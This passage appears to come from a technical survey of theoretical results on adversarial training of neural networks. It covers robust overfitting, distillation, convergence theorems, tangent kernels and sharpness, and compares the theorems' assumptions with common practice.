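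In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, ordinary training mostly learned non-robust features, and adversarial training shifted learning towards robust ones. However, Li and Li built the "robust" test images by matching the internal representation of an adversarially trained network, and the "non-robust" ones by matching that of an ordinarily trained network. It is not very surprising that each kind of training does well on images made from its own representation.

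### Examples that the network cannot learn

Adversarial training generalises well on this patch data, so robust overfitting does not occur. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) produce robust overfitting by adding a few training examples that the network cannot learn robustly.

Lee and Chung study adversarial distillation, which trains a "student" network on altered inputs to match the predicted probabilities of a robust "teacher" network. More robust teachers often produce less robust students. To find out why, Lee and Chung compared 60 training runs of each architecture on CIFAR-10, covering six training methods and taking each network at its most robust point. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for a smaller architecture and 1,559 for a much larger one, so whether an image is "unlearnable"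 depends on the network's capacity.

In the theoretical model, each input has one signal patch, and the remaining patches contain pure noise. The signal is αyu for a learnable example and αyv for an unlearnable one. The student is a two-layer network with cubic activation, and the analysis forces its weights to stay perpendicular to v, so it cannot see the second signal at all. For long enough adversarial training, the theorem gives two outcomes with high probability:

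- If every training example is learnable, the network learns u, its responses to noise stay as small as at the start, and the robust test error tends to zero.
- If a few examples are unlearnable, the network still learns u, but it also memorises the noise in at least one unlearnable example. The robust test error is then at least about 50%, even on new examples that contain the learnable signal.

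Very few bad examples are enough. The theorem allows between a constant number and order log d of them. It also requires d to be at least of order n². With n = 50,000 examples and d = n², log d is about 22.

Memorised noise is harmful because an attacker can exploit the weights that store it. Suppose the noise has standard deviation s per coordinate, and a weight vector is proportional to one noise patch, scaled so that its response to that patch is 1. The absolute values of its weights add up to about 0.8/s. An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore produce a response of about 0.8ρ/s in a noise patch of a new input, and the theorem assumes that ρ is larger than s. The learned signal may not be strong enough to outweigh this response.

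A weakness of the model is that the training attack may alter only the signal patch, whereas the robust test error allows changes everywhere. Lee and Chung regard this as an idealisation that makes the failure more striking. But by the same calculation, a training attack that could also alter the noise patches could cancel the memorised response of 1 whenever ρ exceeds 1.25s, so memorising noise in this way would no longer lower the loss. Putting weights on only the largest noise coordinates might still lower it. The theorem therefore shows that overfitting can arise when the training attack is limited to the signal patch, but leaves open whether unlearnable examples cause overfitting when the attack can alter every patch.

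For distillation, the outcome depends on the teacher's confidence. A teacher that cannot detect v assigns probability 1/2 to each label on the unlearnable examples. The student's loss on these examples is lowest when its score is zero, and its score starts near zero, so training does little to make it memorise noise. Lee and Chung prove that the robust test error then tends to zero, over a training time long enough for a student with a confident teacher to memorise noise. A teacher that detects v is confident on these examples, and the student behaves as in adversarial training, with a robust test error of at least about 50%.

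Experiments support the prediction about teachers. Lee and Chung compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods on CIFAR-10. One was very uncertain on the unlearnable images, with an average entropy of 1.88 out of a maximum of 2.30, and the other was confident, with an average entropy of 0.06. With the uncertain teacher, the students' accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, averaged 50.6%, and their robust accuracy fell 0.5 percentage points from its peak. With the confident teacher, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 40.7%, and robust accuracy fell 7.2 points. The two teachers differ in other ways, but entropy on these images also correlated with student robustness across a larger collection of public models.

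Soft labels may also help by letting the network keep using features that several classes share. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* finds that adversarially trained networks first learn such features, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and rely on them less once robust overfitting begins. A shared feature raises the score of a wrong class, which increases the loss under hard labels but can be consistent with a teacher's probabilities. Both explanations predict that an uncertain teacher is better, so the distillation results alone do not distinguish between them.

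### Ordinary training on clustered data

The benefit of adversarial training depends on how badly ordinary training does, and for two-layer networks there are theorems in both directions.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies ReLU networks on almost perpendicular training inputs of length √d. Some two-layer networks classify these inputs correctly even after perturbations of order √d, comparable to the length of the inputs. But if gradient flow brings the loss to zero, it converges to a network whose classifications much smaller perturbations can change, whatever the starting weights. The same perturbation works for every network that gradient flow might reach. Gradient flow tends towards a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1, and small weights do not guarantee that the decision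 boundary is far from the inputs.

A similar failure occurs when the data form clusters around K perpendicular unit vectors μ_1, ..., μ_K, with each label having some of the clusters. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) summarises a 2023 proof by Frei, Vardi and colleagues that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow generalises well on such data but is not robust, although much more robust networks exist. The trained network is not robust because its units learn the average of a class's cluster centres instead of the individual centres. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses this tendency for gradient descent.

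Suppose half of the clusters have each label. A network that has learned the two averages computes, up to scale,

f(x) = σ( Σ_+ μ_k·x ) − σ( Σ_− μ_k·x ),

where the sums run over the positive and negative clusters. At a positive centre, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. An attack of length t that moves slightly away from every positive centre and towards every negative one lowers the first sum by t√K/2 and raises the second by the same amount. It reaches the decision boundary at t = 1/√K, or 0.1 for 100 clusters. The centres are √2 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest centre withstands attacks up to √2/2 ≈ 0.71. The vulnerable direction is again a sum over all the features, like the dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li.

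Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that ordinary training can find an almost perfectly robust classifier on this data if the activation changes. They replace ReLU with its p-th power, suitably normalised, for p > 2. Gradient flow then approaches

F(x) = Σ_+ σ(μ_k·x)^p − Σ_− σ(μ_k·x)^p.

A high power p suppresses many small responses, much as the threshold does in the sparse-coding network. If an attacker starts at a positive centre and spreads the attack evenly over J negative centres, reaching the boundary requires a squared length of at least J^e/(1 + J^e), where e = 1 − 2/p. For p = 3, this is smallest at J = 1, where it is 1/2, so spreading the attack doesn't help and the attacker needs the full radius of 0.71. For p = 1 and J = 50, it is 1/51, which gives a radius of only 0.14.

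If ν is the typical length of the noise around each centre, then with high probability on a new input, the trained network withstands attacks of radius up to √2/2 minus a term of order ν^{2/p}. No classifier can do substantially better, because at radius √2/2 every classifier has a robust error of at least the smaller class's share of the data.

The theorem requires that, at initialization, every unit is already clearly closer to one centre of its class than to the others, or clearly away from all of them, and that every centre has at least one unit. Random weights in high dimensions do not satisfy this. The weights must also start at a scale of about ν^{8K}, which is 10^{−160} for ν = 0.1 and K = 20. The theorem uses squared loss and covers a window of training time. In Min and Vidal's experiments, training from ordinary small random weights also worked. In 2,000 dimensions with 20 clusters,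 a two-layer network with p = 3 was almost optimally robust, while a two-layer ReLU network, a deeper ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier were not.

The data here differ from Li and Li's in that all cluster centres have the same length, so the network has no weak, common feature to learn first. The activation alone does not explain the difference in results, since Li and Li's network also cubes small inputs and ordinary training still makes it vulnerable. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that ordinary training achieves the best possible robustness on some Gaussian mixtures with linear labels, and conclude that explaining adversarial examples requires both the structure of the data and the behaviour of gradient descent.

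### How fast gradient descent reaches the robust solution

Even where ordinary training tends towards the most robust network, it may take a long time to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove this for a network with two ReLU units,

f(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂),

and two training points, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The best decision boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both points. For almost every start with an exponential loss below 0.5, and any fixed step size up to 0.5, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point approaches 1, but the shortfall shrinks only like 1/log t.

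Eventually each unit responds to only one training point. Every update then raises w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, and lowers w₂ by the amount that it adds to b₂. The boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The two units' updates become equal over time, so the numerator approaches a constant c that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows like log(ηt), because the exponential loss makes each update smaller as the scores rise. The shortfall is therefore about |c|/log(ηt). The same calculation applies to gradient flow, so finite steps do not cause the slow convergence.

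With zero starting biases, the boundary starts at 0. If the two weights differ in size, training first moves the boundary away, then slowly brings it back. Of 10,000 runs from standard random weights, 2,368 classified both points correctly. Smorodinsky and colleagues calculate that |c| exceeds 1 in about 10% of such cases. With |c| = 1 and their step size of 0.05, reducing the shortfall to 1% would take around 10⁴⁴ steps.

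They call this rate prohibitively slow, but the robustness shortfall is modest in this example. At the median |c| of about 0.38, it is about 3% after a million steps, and at |c| = 1 it is about 8%. Their explicit lower bound for finite times is only about 1% after a million steps. They argue, without proving it, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since a large network can contain this small one. The slow rate also depends on a loss that keeps the weights growing. Under the squared loss in Min and Vidal's theorem, the weights settle at a finite size, and the network comes close to the robust classifier in a time that grows only logarithmically as the cluster noise shrinks.

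## How much of the theory carries over to deep networks

Gao and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for networks of any depth, and a few other theorems describe the direction of the weights or the infinite-width limit. Most of what researchers know about adversarial training of deep networks comes from experiments, some of which contradict the assumption that weights stay close to their initial values.

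### A convergence theorem for many layers

Gao and colleagues study a network with H hidden ReLU layers, each m units wide. A fixed random matrix maps the input to m dimensions, H trainable m × m matrices follow, and a fixed random output layer produces the score. After each gradient step, training projects every trainable matrix back to within R/√m of its starting value, where the distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in the entries.

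The theorem assumes inputs of norm 1 and a convex, smooth loss with bounded slope. It requires

- a width of at least order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, and at least order d²;
- a step size of order ε/(mH²);
- order R²H²/ε² steps.

With high probability, the lowest attack loss along the run is then within ε of the lowest worst-case loss in the allowed region. The proof combines the same regret argument with a bound on how nonlinear a deep network can be so close to its starting weights. As with two layers, the theorem holds for any attack, but it bounds the trained network's worst-case loss only if the attack is nearly exact.

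For H = 10, ε = 0.1 and R = 1, the width is about 10²³ before constants, so each trainable matrix has about 10⁴⁶ entries. Training takes only about 10,000 steps, which is realistic. Each matrix starts with a norm of about 4 × 10¹¹ and can move by about 3 × 10⁻¹². This small movement can still change the output by about R per layer, because the gradient with respect to each matrix has length about √m.

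Greater depth only worsens the bound, since doubling the depth H multiplies the required width by 65,536 and the number of steps by four. A deeper network might have more robust reference weights near its starting weights, which would lower the loss that training has to match, but Gao and colleagues do not prove this. Their proof that robust reference weights exist covers only two-layer networks, a restriction they justify on the grounds that deep networks contain two-layer ones.

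That existence proof also relies on starting the units in pairs whose outputs cancel. The deep network has no such pairs, so its output starts at a typical size of about 1.4. Bartlett and colleagues' result on random deep networks suggests that a small gradient step on the input can flip the sign of this starting output. Robust reference weights would have to outweigh the starting output, and the two-layer proof does not show that they can.

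### The direction of the weights in deep networks

For linear classifiers, adversarial training converges to the direction with the largest robust margin. In *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Lv and Zhu (2022) look for a similar result for deep networks.

Their first result concerns deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation in between. On linearly separable data, the product of these matrices converges in direction to the ordinary max-margin direction of the unaltered data. This agrees with the theory for linear models, where ℓ2 attacks do not change the max-margin direction. Under ℓ∞ attacks, even a single linear layer can converge to a different direction, as Feng and Paudice's two-point dataset showed.

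The second result covers nonlinear homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. It does not require linearly separable data. Under gradient flow with FGSM or PGD attacks, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem of maximising the margin on the adversarial examples. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum but may not be optimal. Ordinary training also tends towards KKT points, which can be far from robust, as the result for nearly perpendicular inputs showed.

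The margin also covers only the inputs that the attack produces, so a network with a large margin may still misclassify an allowed input that the attack misses.

The step sizes are a further limitation. Feng and Paudice report that Lv and Zhu's analysis requires steps that are exponentially small in the dimension, as the first result for linear classifiers did. *Analyzing the Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training from a Generalized Margin Perspective* (Lyu and Zhu, 2025) has the same requirement and also assumes robustly linearly separable data. On such data, a linear classifier could already withstand every attack on the training set, so a deep network would be unnecessary.

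### How the tangent kernel changes during training

In the near-initialisation theory, the network is almost linear in its weights, so its tangent kernel should stay almost constant during training, which experiments can check. The tangent kernel is the inner product of the network's weight gradients at two inputs, and it measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at the other.

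For wide two-layer networks and small steps, the theory predicts vulnerability well. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, calculated attacks from the infinite-width kernel and the training data, without using the trained weights. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 cars and planes, these attacks were about as effective against ordinarily trained networks as attacks that used the networks' own gradients. Both kinds of attack eventually reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

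They also split the kernel's predictions into components, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix on the training data. Components with large eigenvalues tended to be robust, and training fits those first. This may explain why robustness falls as ordinary training continues. But discarding the non-robust components did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust, which suggests that adversarial training has to change the kernel itself.

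In deep networks, the kernel changes during adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe trained a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD with a radius of 8/255. The kernel changed more than in ordinary training during the first few epochs (passes through the data), then almost stopped changing. The kernel from ordinary training kept growing and ended up orders of magnitude larger. Adversarial training also concentrated more of the kernel on its 20 largest eigenvalues.

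Loo, Hasani and colleagues, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, found a similar pattern in ResNet-18 networks. The kernel was close to its final form within about 30 of 100 epochs, and that form differed from the one ordinary training produced. The adversarial kernel was also less specialised by class, which fits the finding that adversarially trained networks use features that several classes share.

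To test how much of the robustness comes from the kernel, Loo and colleagues froze it partway through training and discarded the network's predictions. They then trained a new model, linear in the frozen gradient features, only on unaltered images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a radius of 4/255.

| Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network after 100 epochs of adversarial training | 51.8% |
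| Linear model on that network's kernel | 55.5% |
| Linear model on the adversarial kernel from about epoch 10 | 62.1% |
| Network after 100 epochs of ordinary training | About 0% |
| Linear model on the ordinary network's kernel | 41.4% |

When the linear model was also trained adversarially, its robust accuracy reached 76.1%. Surprisingly, this simpler model does much better than the full network. A stronger attack than PGD might reduce the difference.

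These results suggest a way to keep part of the theory. The regret argument requires the network to be almost linear around its starting point, but that point does not have to be random. If the kernel settles after 10 or 30 epochs, one could apply the argument from then on, and the frozen-kernel experiments suggest that fairly robust reference weights exist nearby. One would still have to prove that the network is almost linear at every allowed input, because Loo and colleagues measured the kernel on 500 training images and an attack searches far more inputs.

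The kernel may also start changing again late in training. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The kernel barely changed between epochs 10 and 100, then changed sharply after the first cut and kept changing until the end of training. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, robust overfitting also began shortly after the first learning rate cut, so the phase in which the network is nearly linear may end at about the time robust overfitting begins.

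Unlike Loo and colleagues, they found that different training methods reached almost the same kernel before the first cut, so they trained on unaltered images for the first 100 epochs and used PGD only after that. Training time fell from 18,000 to 11,500 seconds, and robust accuracy stayed about the same. Switching at epoch 140 reduced the time to 8,900 seconds. The two papers disagree about the early kernels, but Loo and colleagues also found that the kernel changed only slightly when they switched from ordinary to adversarial training at epoch 50.

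### Kernel explanations of robust overfitting

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, assume that the kernel stays constant and use this to explain robust overfitting. They prove that over any fixed training time, an adversarially trained network with any number of layers approaches a linearised one as its widths go to infinity. The activation must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and both training and the attack use gradient flow. The attack starts at the original input and follows the gradient for a fixed time. A learning rate controls its strength, and it has no fixed radius.

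With the squared loss, the linearised attack has a simple effect. Let e_i be the prediction error on training example i, and let k_i be the squared length of the network's input gradient there at the start of training. The error grows at rate η_i k_i times itself during the attack, so after an attack of duration S with learning rate η_i it is

e_i · exp(k_i η_i S).

The linearised training step uses this larger error but takes the weight gradient at the unaltered input. Adversarial training is then ordinary training with each example's error multiplied by its own factor. These factors change the path of training, but it still stops only when every error is zero. In a linearised network, the starting weights and the fitted training labels determine the final function, so adversarial training ends at the same function as ordinary training.

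Fu and Wang call this "AT degeneration" and argue that it causes robust overfitting. Any robustness appears partway through training and then fades, which would also explain why early stopping helps. (Their formula for the function at intermediate times is exact only if the ratios between the factors stay constant, because the matrices in it otherwise do not commute. The end point is the same either way.)

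The conclusion depends heavily on the form of the attack. Once an example's error is zero, the squared loss has no gradient at the original input, so an attack that starts there leaves the input unchanged. With a fixed-radius attacker, the worst-case loss is still positive when the error is zero, as the least-squares calculation for linear models showed. Training therefore keeps shrinking the weights after the model fits the original examples and does not end at the ordinary solution. The theorem also fixes the training time before the width goes to infinity, so it does not directly cover very long training of a given network.

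Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, keep a fixed radius and reach a different end point. They study kernel regression as the attack radius ρ and the penalty on the size of the function both go to zero. If the penalty is much smaller than ρ², their limiting formula gives a function that fits every training label and is flat at every training input. If the penalty is much larger than ρ², it gives a function close to ordinary kernel regression. The paper's list of special cases swaps these two limits.

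Making a function flat at the training inputs can make it steeper elsewhere. For example, a cubic curve that joins two points and is flat at both is 1.5 times as steep in the middle as a straight line between them. Zhang and Li show that adversarial training without a penalty can have a larger test error and Lipschitz constant than ordinary kernel regression, while a suitable penalty can make both smaller.

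The two papers therefore explain robust overfitting by opposite effects. In Fu and Wang's model the attack gradually loses its effect, while in Zhang and Li's it distorts the function too much. Zhang and Li's attack is closer to the one used in practice, but both explanations assume a fixed kernel, which real networks do not have.

Fu and Wang also tested how much robustness a fixed kernel can provide. Their method, Adv-NTK, takes the infinite-width solution and directly learns the factors for the training examples, using PGD attacks on held-out examples. The table gives robust test accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 after training on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images.

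| Architecture | Finite network, adversarial training | Infinite width, no attack | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| 5 fully connected layers | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| 10 fully connected layers | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |

A fixed kernel can support some robustness. The comparison with finite networks is less informative at ten layers, where adversarially trained networks scored exactly 10% in every run. A network that always predicts the same class would also score 10%, so training probably failed. All these figures are well below the roughly 50% that adversarially trained ResNets reach at the same radius with the full training set.

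### Sharpness under attack

Theorems about gradient descent often assume a step size η small enough for the loss to fall at every step. How small η must be depends on the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of the weights. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows if λ is above 2/η. In ordinary training with the full dataset at each step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around it, a behavior called the edge of stability.

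Feng and Paudice found that adversarial training behaves differently. The sharpness rose at first, then began to oscillate and gradually fell far below 2/η. They measured it with the altered inputs held fixed, as the outer loop treats them. The experiments used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, the squared loss and four small architectures:

- a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units;
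- a network with two convolutional layers;
- a residual network with nine blocks;
- a vision transformer with four layers.

The pattern was the same for FGSM and PGD, for ℓ∞ radii from 2/255 to 4/255, and for ℓ2 radii from 28/255 to 112/255. It also appeared on SVHN for the last three architectures.

One possible cause is that the attack alters the inputs differently at every step, so the loss being minimized keeps changing. To check this, Feng and Paudice replaced the attack with small random changes to the data. The sharpness then behaved much as in ordinary training, so the changes have to be adversarial to produce the effect.

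They also analyse a model with two weights, u and v, that predicts v(u + z) for an input z. The only training example has z = 0 and target 0, and the attacker can move z by up to ρ. The loss is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

Without an attack, the error is uv, so any point with u = 0 is a minimum, however large v is. From suitable starting weights, gradient descent ends at such a point with a sharpness of v², just below 2/η. With an attack, the worst error is (|u| + ρ)|v|, which is zero only if v = 0. Because v is the slope of the prediction with respect to the input, training against the attack pushes v toward zero, which also reduces the sharpness. The final sharpness is of order η + ρ². For η = 0.005 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 0.015 before constants, compared with about 400 in ordinary training.

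A training step can raise the worst-case loss even when sharpness is low, because measuring sharpness with fixed inputs leaves out the kinks that appear when the attacker switches from one alteration to another. In the earlier two-gradient example, the loss is linear for each fixed alteration, so the sharpness is zero, yet a step can still raise the worst-case loss. The training loss also oscillated in Feng and Paudice's networks while the sharpness was falling.

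The experiments use radii of at most half the usual 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and train on the full dataset, while practical training uses small batches. They therefore do not show how sharpness changes in standard adversarial training of large networks. Feng and Paudice leave open what causes the decline in networks more complicated than their two-weight model.

### Collapse under a weak attack

Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse under FGSM training described in the first section, is the clearest example of a failure that the attack-loss theorems do not rule out. If the attack in Gao and colleagues' theorem is FGSM, the theorem guarantees only a low loss on FGSM inputs, which a collapsed network also has.

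Keeping the weights with the lowest attack loss could even select a collapsed network, because the FGSM loss can keep falling during the collapse, as it did in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network. Testing each set of weights on held-out images with a stronger attack avoids this, but the theorems give no guarantee for weights chosen that way.

The collapse probably requires the weights to move far from their starting values. Wide networks with random weights are almost linear over small changes in the input, so FGSM is close to the worst-case attack on them. This fits Pan's explanation that the collapse comes from a drift in the weights that does not show up in the training loss. But Wang and colleagues proved that two-layer networks trained lazily, with weights that stay near their starting values, remain vulnerable to a single gradient step.

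Li, Li and colleagues propose that FGSM leaves a shortcut in the altered images, a pattern that lets the network classify them during training but does not carry over to test images. To test this, they deliberately created a shortcut in a training method that normally avoids robust overfitting, by applying the same random augmentation, such as the same rotation, to every image in a batch. The network lost robustness on test images in a similar way to an FGSM-trained one, and its kernel became similar too. Adding separate noise to each image in FGSM training prevented this loss of robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

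This shows that a shortcut can cause a similar loss of robustness, but it doesn't show that FGSM creates such a shortcut. The noise may also help for other reasons, because it changes where the attack starts and makes the altered images more varied. The noise-amplifying filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found is more direct evidence of a cause, although it comes from a much smaller network.

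### The theorems' assumptions and common practice

Deep networks have become considerably more robust without guarantees of this kind. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used very large networks and generated training images, and reported about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

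Much narrower networks than the theorems require train successfully, so the assumptions about width probably matter less in practice than those about the attacker.

| | In the theorems | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ (Gao and colleagues) or infinite (Fu and Wang) | Usually hundreds or thousands of units or channels per layer |
| Trained layers | Output layer frozen in most two-layer theorems; first and last layers frozen in Gao and colleagues' deep theorem | All layers |
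| Step size | Order ε/(mH²), exponentially small in the dimension, or infinitely small | For example, 0.1 at first and 0.001 at the end |
| Data per step | Usually the whole training set | Batches of, for example, 128 images |
| Attacker | Any attack, for a bound on the attack loss; an exact or nearly exact one, for the worst-case loss | FGSM or about 10 steps of PGD |
| Data | Often inputs of norm 1, with robust reference weights near the start; for some results on direction, robust linear separability | Natural images, with no proof that either condition holds |
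| Weights chosen | The step with the lowest attack loss, or the limit of endless training | The last weights, or the best ones on held-out images under PGD |
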